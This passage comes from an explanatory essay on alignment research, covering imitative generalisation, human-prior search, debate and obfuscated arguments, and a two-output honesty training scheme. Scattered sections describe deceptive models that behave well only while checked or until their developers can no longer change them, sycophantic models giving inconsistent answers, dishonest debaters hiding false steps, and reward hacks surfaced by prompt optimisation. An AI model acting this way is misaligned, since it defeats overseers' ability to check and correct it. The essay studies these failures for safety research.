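Systematic errors in *D* favour explanations that reproduce them, and six bad labels are enough to overturn a prior of a million to one. The same arithmetic that reduced the honest answerer's advantage over the human predictor also applies to a human prior.

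However, the search can also include explanations that describe the errors as errors. A third guide might say that a husky is a wolf-like dog, and that about half the pictures of other dogs on snow are labelled "husky" by mistake. Suppose the extra clause lowers the guide's log prior by 6 bits. It doesn't affect the score on the original 100 pictures, since none of them shows another breed on snow, and with it each mislabelled picture lowers the score by only 1 bit. This guide scores −26 with no mislabelled pictures and −36 with ten. It scores higher than the plain description from the second bad label onwards, and higher than the snow rule until the sixteenth. The labellers can read the clause, so they can ignore it when the developers ask them what breed a dog in *D′* really is. They couldn't do this if a network had learnt the same exception in its weights.

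Barnes concedes that dog breeds are an unexciting use of the method. In real life the labellers would consult a book, or look through *D* and make their own notes. The method is for cases where the relationship between questions and answers is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

It also has to deal with worse explanations than the snow rule. On AXRP, Barnes described one consisting of a large neural network and the instruction to copy its output. This explanation fits the training answers extremely well, but a person who follows it on *D′* only passes on the network's answers, and the developers still don't know whether those are any good. People would have to find "trust this black box" implausible enough that any explanation which sets out some of the network's knowledge in readable form can beat it. Barnes thought this was perhaps feasible but confusing, and said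 that nobody yet had a version of the method that seemed likely to work.

### The correspondence with Bayesian updating

The objective is Bayes' rule in logarithms. For someone who starts with a prior over explanations and then sees all of *D*, the probability of an explanation is

*P*(*z* | *D*) = Prior(*z*) × Π *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) ÷ *P*(*D*).

*P*(*D*) is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. Taking logarithms of the rest turns the product into a sum and gives the objective. The search therefore finds the explanation that people would consider most probable if they could update on every example in *D*, which they can't do by themselves.

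The product is correct only if, once you accept *z*, the answer to one question gives no further information about the answer to another. This assumption lets people judge examples one at a time. It also means that *z* must contain every general lesson worth learning from *D*, because nothing else carries over from one question to the next.

Choosing the single most probable explanation is cruder than full Bayesian updating, as the husky example shows. After four mislabelled pictures, "wolf-like dog" leads "white pixels below" by 4 bits, or 16 to 1. If these are the only two candidates, the snow rule has a probability of about 6 per cent after four bad labels, 50 per cent after five and about 94 per cent after six. A Bayesian would weight both rules by these probabilities when labelling a husky on grass. A search for the single best explanation would use only the sensible rule after four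 bad labels and only the snow rule after six.

Christiano intended *z* to be able to express doubt. It might say, for instance, that the number of people whom each carrier of a disease infects lies somewhere between two and three, with all values in that range equally likely. In general, *z* would then be a probability distribution over hypotheses *h* instead of one hypothesis. The prior term becomes a penalty for how far *z* has moved from people's starting beliefs, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures, and the search maximises

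E[Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*)] − KL(*z* ‖ prior),

where E is the average over the hypotheses in *z*. The best *z* is then exactly the Bayesian's distribution after seeing *D*. With five mislabelled pictures, it would give each of the two husky rules a probability of one half.

It is less clear whether anyone knows how to do this in practice. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical walk-through from 2022, treats *z*\* as a single best explanation, because it is hard to see how the concrete descriptions of the method could produce anything else. Christiano's wording sometimes suggests this too, as when he describes *z*\* as the set of assumptions and estimates that works best on the historical data.

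The correspondence also explains the name "learning the prior". A network's inductive bias acts as a prior. Christiano thinks this prior is the wrong one, and that this makes networks both unsafe and data-inefficient. He worries partly that the prior may favour the human predictor. *Notes on Learning the Prior* distinguishes this from the worry that a model with goals of its own might predict well only because doing so serves some unrelated goal, and stop once it expects that nobody can penalise it.

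Christiano also gave an informal argument that training might find a model like that. If the network's prior is poor, a model that contains a better way of reasoning can outperform the alternatives, so training will tend to select it. The simplest good reasoner might be one that pursues a goal. If the developers gave the system a prior as good as any it could learn, such a model would have no advantage. He said it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice.

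### Imitating people who know more

The final model is still a human predictor, since its training rewards it only for matching what people say, but it predicts the answers of people who have *z*\*.

Suppose a labeller who knows nothing about breeds has 100 names to choose from. When she sees a husky on grass, she can only guess, so she gives "husky" a probability of 1 per cent. With *z*\* in front of her, she gives it 93 per cent. The final model learns to output 93 per cent, which is far from her unaided answer, *P*(*y* | *x*), but agrees with her informed answer, *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*\*). Imitative generalisation therefore leads a model to depart from what people would say by themselves without training it to contradict the people it learns from.

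In the example of Alice and the blackmailer, *D* might include old recordings of payments whose real purpose came out later. By comparing explanations across thousands of these cases, the search might find that repeated payments to a stranger after a tense phone call are often blackmail. A labeller who reads this before watching Alice pay the man might write "blackmail" instead of "loan".

This only works if *D* records what actually happened. If it recorded the labellers' first impressions instead, nearly all of these payments would appear in *D* as loans, and a *z* that classified them as loans would score well. Forecasting suits the method because the outcomes eventually become known. If nobody ever finds out the answer to a question, the search has no way to correct people's impressions.

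Imitative generalisation also relies on people to translate *z*\* into an answer in English, whereas schemes that train a model to answer honestly keep that translation inside the network. The final model's answers can therefore be no better than the ones people give using *z*\*. Barnes hopes for something like the answer a person would give after learning from all the data the model learnt from. Christiano was more guarded about the basic version, in which people get a *z* of a few pages. He thought its forecasts might not even match those of a person who had spent years practising on *D*. He wanted to use amplification or debate, two ways of extending human judgement with AI help, so that people could draw on a much larger *z*.

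He also expected the search to be difficult. Finding a good *z* may be much harder than fitting a network to *D*, and the likelihood model has to learn how people answer under different explanations, which is more than an ordinary network has to learn. If the method costs too much or predicts too poorly, developers will have a strong reason to use ordinary training instead.

### Rare failures

In a comment on Christiano's proposal, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, questioned whether IID data are as safe as they sound. Suppose a model trains on *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* more questions from the same pool. Although the model can't tell whether it is in training or in use, it could give a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10*N*) each time. It would probably get through training without giving one, but still have a good chance of causing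 a catastrophe later.

With *N* = 10,000, the probability of a catastrophic answer is 1 in 100,000 per question. The chance that none occurs in training is about 90 per cent, but the chance that at least one occurs among the next 100,000 answers is about 63 per cent. Testing doesn't help much. If the developers check 10,000 answers and find no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 30 failures in 100,000 answers.

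Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo. With unlimited IID data, training would settle on the right behaviour, but with a finite amount it could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves some percentage of the time.

Christiano accepted the objection. IID training bounds only the average quality of the answers, so developers need another way to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He had in mind some generalisation of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on those. But he argued that without something like imitative generalisation, developers aren't "even in the game". If nobody can tell whether an answer is good or bad, even a clever search for bad answers won't help, and the model may not be giving good answers even on average.

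He also granted that, in the real world, the questions will change between training and use. He considered this the ordinary problem of making networks robust, and he meant his proposal to reduce the harder problem to that one. Another reader asked whether an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool it, and he said it would.

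His reply is a good answer to the charge that the method achieves nothing. Under the plain strategy, a model could mislead people on every question they can't check. Under imitative generalisation, if people with *z*\* answer well, a model that misled them that often would fail a test on a few hundred questions. The reply is less reassuring about a model with goals of its own. *Notes on Learning the Prior* objects that real data don't come from a fixed source, and that a model might learn to keep track of the date or to notice when its developers can no longer change it. Unlike Kokotajlo's model, which misbehaves at random, such a model could answer perfectly for as long as anyone was checking, and so get a perfect score on the IID test.

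## What the learned explanation can be, and whether people can judge it

So far *z* has been a sentence or two about huskies, which anyone can read and judge in seconds. For the method to be worth using, *z* has to contain roughly what a neural network would learn from *D*, in a form that a computer can search for and people can understand. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes calls the choice of form a core difficulty. She and Christiano considered a text, a neural network with written labels, and a text so long that another model has to produce it piece by piece.

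### A text

A text works best for facts. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gives the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which you can't find by splitting the question into simpler ones because someone eventually has to go and look. A network learns many such facts in training, and a reference manual can state each one in a line.

Searching for a good text is hard because a text has no numbers to adjust gradually, as a network does, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words. Christiano suggests letting people guide the search. They write candidate explanations, or propose small edits to the current one, and a model learns to imitate them. If that model turns a short list of numbers into a text, the search can adjust those numbers and will mostly find texts that a person might have written. This requires the imitating model to be fairly easy to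 train, and searching over those numbers to be no harder than training an ordinary network. Christiano found both plausible in 2020.

Text is also a poor way to pass on skills. Barnes points out that explaining in words how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing somebody a few examples, and that people who look for features they can name may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. Adding a diagram to *z* would help a little. Christiano's example is an image classifier in which a certain kind of curve is strong evidence that an object is part of a book. You can describe the curve in words, but the description is far longer than the few numbers it replaces, and a network contains a very large number of such associations.

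Some knowledge would be useless to people even if it were all written down. Suppose a network with a billion parameters predicts the future by simulating atoms. A manual could print all billion numbers, but Christiano told Filan that "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text". Reading the numbers would take about 32 years at one per second, and someone who had mastered them could predict the positions of atoms without being able to tell where the people would be.

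### Instructions that a search has written

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) tests part of the idea on language models. It uses a method called GEPA to search over system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. One model, the executor, attempts some tasks under the current prompt and gets a reward for each response. Another model, the optimiser, sees the tasks, responses and rewards, and proposes a better prompt. GEPA repeats this and keeps the prompts that score best. It stores what it learns in the prompt instead of the executor's weights.

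The researchers tested, in three settings, what happens when the reward can be earned in a way that the developers didn't intend. They expected the optimiser to discover the trick and write it into the prompt in plain English, where people could see it. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, deleting the descriptions of unwanted behaviour from the finished prompt made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate gains in performance. The abstract also describes ways to guide the search with a model trained by reinforcement learning and to shorten the prompts, because unhelpful instructions make them harder to interpret.

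In the husky example, the optimiser finds a guide containing both "look for a wolf-like dog" and "check for white pixels below", and somebody deletes the second instruction before the model sees any dogs on grass. This is good evidence that a search can put useful lessons, and bad ones, into words that people can recognise and edit.

It leaves out much of imitative generalisation, though. Only the reward determines which prompts survive, so the search has no equivalent of the human prior, and people apply their judgement afterwards by editing the prompt. This works if they notice the bad instruction, but nothing in the search favours a more plausible one in its place. The experiments also don't test transfer to questions that people can't judge, because measuring the legitimate gains requires a trusted way to score the responses.

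Another difference is that the reader of the prompt is a language model. Suppose the search finds that "classify the dog as a kennel-club judge would" raises the executor's score. The instruction is legible, but it works because the executor already has the judge's knowledge in its weights. A labeller who can't tell the breeds apart would learn nothing from it. Imitative generalisation would give this prompt a low score, because the likelihood model predicts what a *person* would answer when given *z*. So people can learn from a legible prompt what a model is doing without gaining the knowledge to do it themselves.

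Commenters on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* noted the resemblance to imitative generalisation and proposed a way to find out what the prompt leaves out. Developers would train one copy of the model by reinforcement learning, capture the difference between it and the prompted copy in a small set of weight changes, and use interpretability tools to work out what those changes do. They would then add the missing lesson to the prompt and repeat. This would measure how much the prompt leaves out, but it relies on people being able to interpret weights, as does the next form of *z*.

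### A network with labels

The explanation *z* could be a network with written annotations of its parts, rather than words that replace the network. In Barnes's example, one annotation is that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another is that the last neuron indicates a husky. A labeller who accepts the annotations can run the network on a photograph and see which parts respond. If the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are all active, she can call the dog a husky. She can also use the same detectors to answer other questions about the picture.

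The search adjusts the weights and the annotations together and scores them as a single explanation. It can start from a network trained on *D* in the ordinary way, which already contains detectors for many features of dogs.

Unlike a text, an annotated network lets people leave some parts of the explanation out. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. A text would have to take her through each picture pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges and combining them into shapes. With an annotated network, she only needs to know that the ear detector is active, so the written part of *z* can be much shorter.

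The danger is a false annotation. If the search writes "husky detector" on a part that really detects snow, the annotated network still predicts the labels in *D* just as well, because every husky in *D* stands on snow. Since the mistake doesn't lower the likelihood, the prior has to penalise it. The prior can do so because people judge both whether the annotations sound sensible and whether the network's structure fits them.

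Suppose the part labelled "husky detector" becomes active when its inputs add up to more than 1. Snow contributes 1.2, and the ears, tail and coat of a wolf-like dog contribute 0.1 each.

| Picture | Total input | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | 1.5 | active |
| Greyhound on grass | 0 | inactive |
| Empty field of snow | 1.2 | active |
| Husky on grass | 0.3 | inactive |

The detector makes no mistakes on the training pictures because they are all like the first two rows. But a person who looks at the connections can see that snow alone is enough to activate it and that the whole dog without snow isn't. She can doubt that this is a husky detector without knowing what a husky looks like or seeing a picture of one on grass.

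This check depends on the annotations of the inputs. If the search had also labelled the snow input "fluffy coat", the connections would look sensible, and she would have to go back another layer to find that the "coat" consists of white pixels near the bottom of the picture. People will therefore miss a false account of the network only if it is plausible at every layer down to the pixels, or if they stop checking before they reach an implausible part. They could check all of a small network but would need help with a large one, and Barnes says it isn't clear what annotations would let people understand a computation well enough to use all its knowledge or to judge its plausibility.

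### Microscope AI

Searching for an annotated network is close to Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a network in the ordinary way and then study what it has learnt. People use that knowledge to do the task themselves, instead of running the network to make decisions. If they find something wrong in the network, they can also remove or change it.

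Imitative generalisation differs from Microscope AI mainly in when human judgement comes in. A network trained for Microscope AI might learn the snow rule, because its inductive bias determines what it learns, and people would then have to spot the rule with their tools. In imitative generalisation, the human prior is part of the score during the search, so it can steer the search away from the snow rule before anyone needs to remove it. Barnes describes the method as searching directly over representations that people can understand, instead of training a network first and then trying to extract one.

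Both ideas depend on the understandable representation existing. Work on image classification is somewhat encouraging. A team at OpenAI built a collection of visualisations, also called Microscope, of every significant neuron and layer in several well-known networks. Barnes reports that the team learnt a lot about how to identify dog breeds by exploring it. She adds that it is hard to say whether such tools let a person use everything the network knows. People also already had the concepts needed to understand dog breeds.

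*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if only something like a trained network's weights can match its performance, then a workable *z* would be an interpretation of that network. In that case, developers might do better to work on interpretability directly.

### A library that nobody reads in full

Christiano's first hope, in 2020, was to keep *z* as text and make it enormous, perhaps a library of books on how the world works, trillions of words long. Reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years without a break, and no computer search could handle the text directly either. So a model would represent the library implicitly, by outputting its *i*th word when given the number *i*.

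He doubted that this would work for a plain sequence of words, and preferred a structure in which each object points to slightly simpler ones, until the simplest are short enough for a person to read. If every page summarises ten more detailed pages, a trillion pages lie twelve steps below the first. A person could reach any of them by reading thirteen pages, and the model would need to expand only one page at a time. The search would adjust a compact list of numbers that determines what the model writes, so the developers would have the list and a model that can turn any part of it into text.

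People would use the library with help from AI, through either debate or amplification. In a debate, two models would argue about "What should we predict about this case, assuming that everything in *z* is true?" and quote the passages that support their answers. In amplification, a person would split the question into parts and pass them to AI assistants, which would each look up something different. Either way, the person sees only a few relevant passages. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to spending a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question.

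That may be enough for answering a question, since a question about a picture of a husky requires only the pages on dogs that look like it. But the search also needs the human prior for *z* as a whole, and people can't judge how plausible the rest of the library is from a few pages on dogs.

### Why the prior does not add up

*Learning the smooth prior* explains why people can't just judge each statement in *z* separately and let the computer combine the results. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote most of the document in January 2021, and Hubinger published it in April 2022 with a discussion between Irving and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher.

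Irving considers several ways of saying nearly the same thing, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf". Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. If one is true, the others almost certainly are too, so the probability that they are all true is also about 0.9. Adding an unrelated statement with a probability of 0.9, such as "tomatoes are usually red", lowers the probability that they are all true to about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

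Adding up logarithms treats the statements as independent. With 100 versions of the husky sentence, the sum gives a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, when the right answer is close to 0.9. Treating related statements as a single statement leads to the opposite error, a probability that is too high. A thousand unrelated claims that are each 99 per cent likely have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of all being true. The search compares explanations by these numbers, so errors of this size could easily change which *z* it selects.

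Irving objects to sorting the statements into groups, one about huskies and one about tomatoes, and counting each group once, because the groups may have no clear boundaries. If a model generates text from a list of numbers, changing those numbers gradually can move the output from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence in many small steps. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, although the first and last are unrelated. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a model produced intermediate sentences of this kind that were almost always grammatical and often kept to the topic of their neighbours. Sometimes a sentence was followed by its negation, which would be worse for *z* because a text containing a contradiction has probability zero.

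Irving hoped that something weaker might be true, namely that one can work out the probability of *z* from the probabilities of all small sets of its statements, say of two or three at a time. He called this the *n*-way assumption and said he didn't know how to make it precise. Taken literally, it is false. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die, and the following events make the point:

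| Events | Each event | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Every event has the same probability in both rows, and so does every pair of events. But a roll of 1 makes all three events in the first row true, while no roll does so in the second. Someone who knows only about pairs therefore can't tell whether three statements have a one-in-four chance of all being true or no chance at all. There are similar examples for larger sets.

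The problem remains even though the search only needs to compare explanations. If two versions of *z* differ in one sentence, how plausible each sentence is still depends on everything else in *z*. For example, "Supply responds strongly to price" may be reasonable by itself but absurd in a library whose other chapters imply the reverse.

A commenter on Barnes's post raised the more basic objection that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. The reply was that science mostly improves the likelihood term, by collecting data, and that people still rely on a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit. If people with AI help came to believe that a network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. This is a fair answer about individual theories, but it assumes that people can judge *z* as a whole.

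### Judging the whole by debate

Shah thought ordinary debate could handle the problem. In his example, one debater says that *z* has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other debater says 10⁻²⁴, because the second half should get 10⁻¹¹. They split the second half again, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. A person then judges only that sentence, for instance whether "a husky is a type of dog" should have a probability of 0.99 given the rest of *z*.

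Irving replied that the difficulty is in the words "given the rest of *z*". The debaters can tell the judge that nothing else in the library matters much to this sentence, but a judge who accepts that is making a version of the *n*-way assumption. Shah answered that the judge could settle that claim by further debate, with *z* as a large document to quote from. Shah added that if this was impossible, debate would fail on ordinary questions too. Irving didn't accept the last step, because a method can work for one kind of question and fail for another. Neither could say what the transcripts would look like, and Irving took this as some evidence that a workable procedure might not exist.

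He also described how a dishonest debater could exploit the gap. People usually handle complicated arguments by choosing a few statements whose relations they can follow. A debater who chooses the statements can pick ones that look independent but aren't, which can make a plausible set look very unlikely. The debater can also give each statement too high a probability, as long as nobody adds them up.

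Irving's example of such an inconsistency comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A model that tailors its answers to please its audience could support stimulus in one conversation by giving "supply is elastic" a probability of 0.9, and support a higher minimum wage in another by giving "supply is inelastic" a probability of 0.9. Each conversation is consistent on its own, but the two probabilities add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

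Debate already has a remedy for contradictions within a single conversation, called cross-examination. A debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since, and quote the answers to the judge. Irving first thought that cross-examination might turn out to be the best form of imitative generalisation. He changed his mind while writing, because it wouldn't find a contradiction spread over separate conversations. *Learning the smooth prior* proposes a procedure that samples probabilities from all over *z*, estimates whether they add up, and lowers them where they are too high. Hubinger suggested a simpler step in the same direction, where a debater can quote what its opponent would have said if the debate had been about another question.

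Irving didn't claim to know how to build the procedure, but he argued that an assumption can be safe without being exactly true. Computers round their numbers, for example, but in a well-designed calculation the rounding error stays within a known limit, even for inputs chosen to make it large. If researchers understood how badly the *n*-way assumption can fail, they could leave a margin of the right size. The die example shows that for pairs the error can be as large as the difference between 1/4 and 0, so the margin would have to be based on some further fact about the statements in *z*.

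### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people have exposed another weakness in relying on debate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The researchers found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. The rule changes included, for example, requiring explicit claims because debaters had been evasive, and adding cross-examination because debaters would make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later.

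An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few errors that neither debater can locate. A simplified illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of primes that nobody has found. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but she can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, picking out the false claim each time would amount to factoring the number. The honest debater can say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about any long, correct proof.

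In this case the judge might see that factoring is harder than checking a proof, and discount the argument. For the physics questions, the researchers could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The method is to pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, then argue that the claim is true and implies the answer. If the answer is false, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000, assuming they are independent. Around five of them will probably be false, but the debater won't know which.

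Honest arguments were not much tidier. In two that the researchers wrote out, less than half of the argument took around 30 questions and answers, and the judge would often have needed at least 99 per cent confidence in a single step to favour the honest side. They thought that level of confidence was probably too much to ask.

They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose errors serious enough to overturn it. Suppose an argument has a million steps and the judge checks 1,000 of them at random. The judge will almost certainly find an error if 1 per cent of the steps are wrong, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one if a single step is wrong. So an argument is safe to rely on if it is short enough to check, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. Earlier theoretical results were more hopeful because they assumed debaters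 with unlimited computing power, who could always find the bad step.

The prior for a large *z* looks like an especially bad case. It is the probability that every statement in *z* is true, so one false statement is enough to make it low, and the debaters may not know which statement is false.

Imitative generalisation was also supposed to make up for a limit of debate. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from data. An expert who has seen thousands of cases can be justified in 90 per cent confidence without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano mention learning the prior as a way to trust this second kind of knowledge. Barnes explained to a commenter that debate alone could answer the same questions only if debaters could go back through the whole training set at any point in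 an argument, which would take a ridiculous amount of computation. So debate needs *z* to make use of knowledge learned from data, but people need debate, or something like it, to judge *z*. This can still work if judging *z* requires only short or robust arguments, but nobody has shown that it does.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes continuing research on the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation while the honest opponent faces a much harder task. A debate protocol that removed this imbalance would make it easier to find a false statement in *z*, but it would not by itself provide a way to combine many judgements about dependent statements into one prior.

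### Helpers that have to generalise

In the basic method, every network runs on the same kind of cases it learnt from. A commenter on Christiano's proposal asked whether AI helpers bring back the problem of generalising to new kinds of cases. If developers train debaters on *D*, and people then rely on those debaters to use *z* on *D′*, the answers depend on how the debaters generalise.

Christiano's advice about the likelihood model and the final model applies to the helpers too, so helpers that work on *D′* should also train on questions from *D′*. This is possible because people can judge debates about these questions without knowing the answers.

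The model that writes the library might still write sensible pages whenever somebody asks about *D*, and misleading ones on a subject that only comes up in *D′*. Christiano argued that every page should affect the judgment of the prior. A page that helps with nothing in *D* makes *z* longer and less plausible, so a debater who wants to lower the score of *z* has a reason to cite it. He allowed that this might happen only somewhere in the enormous tree of arguments that the debate represents, and not in any debate that people see. His argument therefore depends on the debaters being able to find the page, and obfuscated arguments cast doubt on whether they can.

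The commenter also wondered why the developers would need *z* if they could let the helpers consult *D* itself. Christiano pointed out that the goal is to match an ordinary network, which has learnt from all of *D*, so the helpers would need to do something at least as useful with *D* as ordinary training does. Extracting the lessons once and reusing them takes less work than going through billions of examples for every new question.

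### Competing with an ordinary network

The need to compete with an ordinary network constrains the form of *z* most. Christiano wants the method to be competitive so that developers don't fall back on ordinary training. He told Filan that some researchers worry about this less because they expect people to accept a slightly slower or less capable system if the alternative might destroy the world.

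A network's weights already compress what *D* teaches, and *z* has to hold only as much as they do. Christiano therefore came to expect *z* to be about the size of the network. But he thought that if *z* must also be about as easy to find and as useful for prediction as the weights, it would have to look quite a lot like them. By 2021 he had largely given up on *z* being a huge text produced by another model, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He set aside the limit on reading time and asked whether people could judge a *z* the size of the network even if they had as long as they liked. Irving likewise thought *z* would probably end up being the weights.

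People can't read weights, so something has to connect them to human concepts. Written annotations may be enough where the network has one part for ears and another for tails, but they won't be enough for the simulation of atoms, where no part corresponds to a person and the rule for picking out people might be as complicated as the simulation. In June 2021 Christiano wrote that *z* would sometimes need neural networks to translate between the model's internal representations and human language. He called this a change in his view and said it brings back many of the difficulties of the plain strategy.

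It brings them back because developers have to train the translator, which may also be a human predictor. In the example of Alice, *z* might contain a detailed simulation of the blackmailer, and such a translator would still describe Alice to the labeller as repaying a loan. The labeller would then find *z* plausible, therefore answer "a loan", and pass the mistake on to the final model.

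## Training an honest answer alongside a predicted human answer

If *z* sometimes needs a network to translate it into English, developers need a way to train that network to translate honestly. Christiano had already sketched one in May 2021. He set imitative generalisation aside and considered a single network containing both the world model and the translation. The first step of his proposal addresses only the problem that the honest answerer takes more bits to specify.

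Christiano attributed this disadvantage to specifying language twice, once in the people the world model contains and again in the translation rules. The human predictor specifies the people once and gets the language from them, including their mistakes. He wanted to reverse the order, so that the model specifies the language first and infers from it much of what it needs to know about people.

### Two outputs, filled in over two stages

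The network he had in mind has one world model and two outputs. The honest output answers as the honest answerer would, and the predicted output answers as the human predictor would. The two outputs share almost all of their computation, because most of it goes into figuring out what is going on.

Developers collect questions they are confident people answer correctly, such as whether Alice took the train on a day when the labellers watched her board it. On these trusted questions, the two outputs should match.

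Christiano uses agreement between the two outputs to reduce the information needed to specify the honest one. An ordinary penalty for disagreement would achieve little, because a network could put the human predictor in both outputs and they would never disagree.

Training looks for the network parameters that most probably produced the recorded answers, on the assumption that a random procedure filled them in over two stages. The first stage fills in both outputs and part of the world model, but no facts about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in everything else, including those facts. If the outputs then disagree on the trusted questions, the procedure redraws the second stage until they agree.

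Redrawing until the outputs agree saves bits. Suppose that after a first stage there are 1,024 equally likely ways to fill in the rest, so specifying one takes 10 bits. If the outputs agree under only 8 of them, the procedure always ends with one of those 8, and specifying which one takes only 3 bits, a saving of 7 bits.

In general, let *a* be what the first stage fixes and *b* a way of filling in the rest that makes the outputs agree. The procedure produces this pair with probability

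*p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ *p*(agreement | *a*),

where *p* is the simplicity prior. The saving in bits is −log₂ *p*(agreement | *a*). A first stage gets a large discount if agreement would be a rare coincidence, and no discount if the outputs agree whatever comes next.

A plain simplicity prior could in principle achieve the same saving by favouring a short program that contains the first stage and an instruction to fill in the rest so that the outputs agree. But that program would have to run an enormous search for every question. Christiano's scheme does the search during training, so training takes more compute but the finished model is still fast.

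### The calculation in bits

Christiano's calculation uses the same illustrative figures as before: *N* bits (a trillion) for the world model, 10,000 for the honest output and 1,000 for the predicted one. The first stage specifies half the world model and both outputs, which takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage would ordinarily take another *N*/2 bits, for a total of *N* + 11,000, which is more than training the honest answerer alone would take.

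However, the second stage must produce people whose answers match the honest output on the trusted questions. If the first stage leaves the people almost entirely unspecified, nearly all ways of filling them in produce people who don't use English correctly, so the outputs disagree. Christiano supposes that a randomly specified person is as likely to use English correctly as a randomly specified set of translation rules. Since the rules take 10,000 bits, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in both cases. Requiring the answers to match therefore saves 10,000 bits, and the second stage takes *N*/2 − 10,000 bits.

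| | Human predictor in both outputs | One honest and one predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| World model | *N* | *N* |
| Outputs | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Saved by the agreement condition | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | *N* + 1,000 | *N* + 1,000 |

The left-hand column is based on the assumption that a second copy of the human predictor adds almost no complexity. A model with two copies gets no discount because both of its outputs come from the same modelled person, so they agree however badly that person speaks English.

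One reader of the proposal thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the number of bits needed for each of the two outputs. That would bring the total to *N* + 2,000 and leave the scheme 1,000 bits behind. Christiano replied that 10,000 was right, because the 1,000 bits are needed to look up what the person says and don't affect how rare it is for a randomly specified person to say correct things.

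The assumption about random people is easier to doubt. Christiano gives an example he calls silly, in which the world model follows physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language evolve and take over. Such random worlds might produce competent speakers far more often than random rules produce a correct translation. If the chance of competent speakers were 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, the condition would save only 7,000 bits, and the honest output would still be 3,000 bits short. Christiano thought these cases would be fine once he combined the scheme with amplification, but he didn't work this out.

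### Why the best result is a tie

Requiring the two outputs to agree can't save more bits than it takes to specify the honest output. The outputs can always be made to agree crudely by copying the translation rules into the modelled person, so that she gives the same answers as the honest output. This takes about 10,000 bits, so at least one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the ways to fill in the second stage must meet the requirement. Christiano considered forbidding the second stage from using the honest output, but expected that training would then recreate the same rules inside the world model.

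So the scheme can remove the human predictor's advantage without giving the honest answerer one. Because the totals are equal, the prior gives developers no reason to expect the network in the right-hand column rather than the one in the left. Even if they get the network they want, its two outputs have symmetrical roles in the agreement condition, so the condition doesn't identify which output is honest. Christiano left both problems to the second step of his proposal, which adds questions that ordinary labellers get wrong.

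### The objective for a real network

To apply this to a neural network, Christiano replaced bits with distances between parameter settings. Let θ₀ be the parameters before training, θ₁ the parameters after the first stage, and θ₂ the parameters of the finished network. Up to constants, training maximises

*L*(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λ*C*(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ′ − θ₁‖² − λ*C*(θ′)) dθ′.

| Term | What it measures |
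|---|---|
| *L*(θ₂) | How well the output that developers intend to use predicts the recorded answers |
| ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² | How far the first stage moves from the starting point |
| ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² | How much further the second stage moves |
| λ*C*(θ₂) | The average disagreement *C* between the outputs on the trusted questions, multiplied by a large number λ |
| The logarithm of the integral | How easily the second stage could have reached agreement, summed over every setting θ′ it might have chosen |

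The first four terms reward a network that fits the data, stays near its starting point and has outputs that agree. The last term, the only unusual one, subtracts the logarithm of an integral. If few settings near θ₁ make the outputs agree, the integral is small and its logarithm is very negative, so subtracting it raises the score. This increase corresponds to the 10,000 bits saved.

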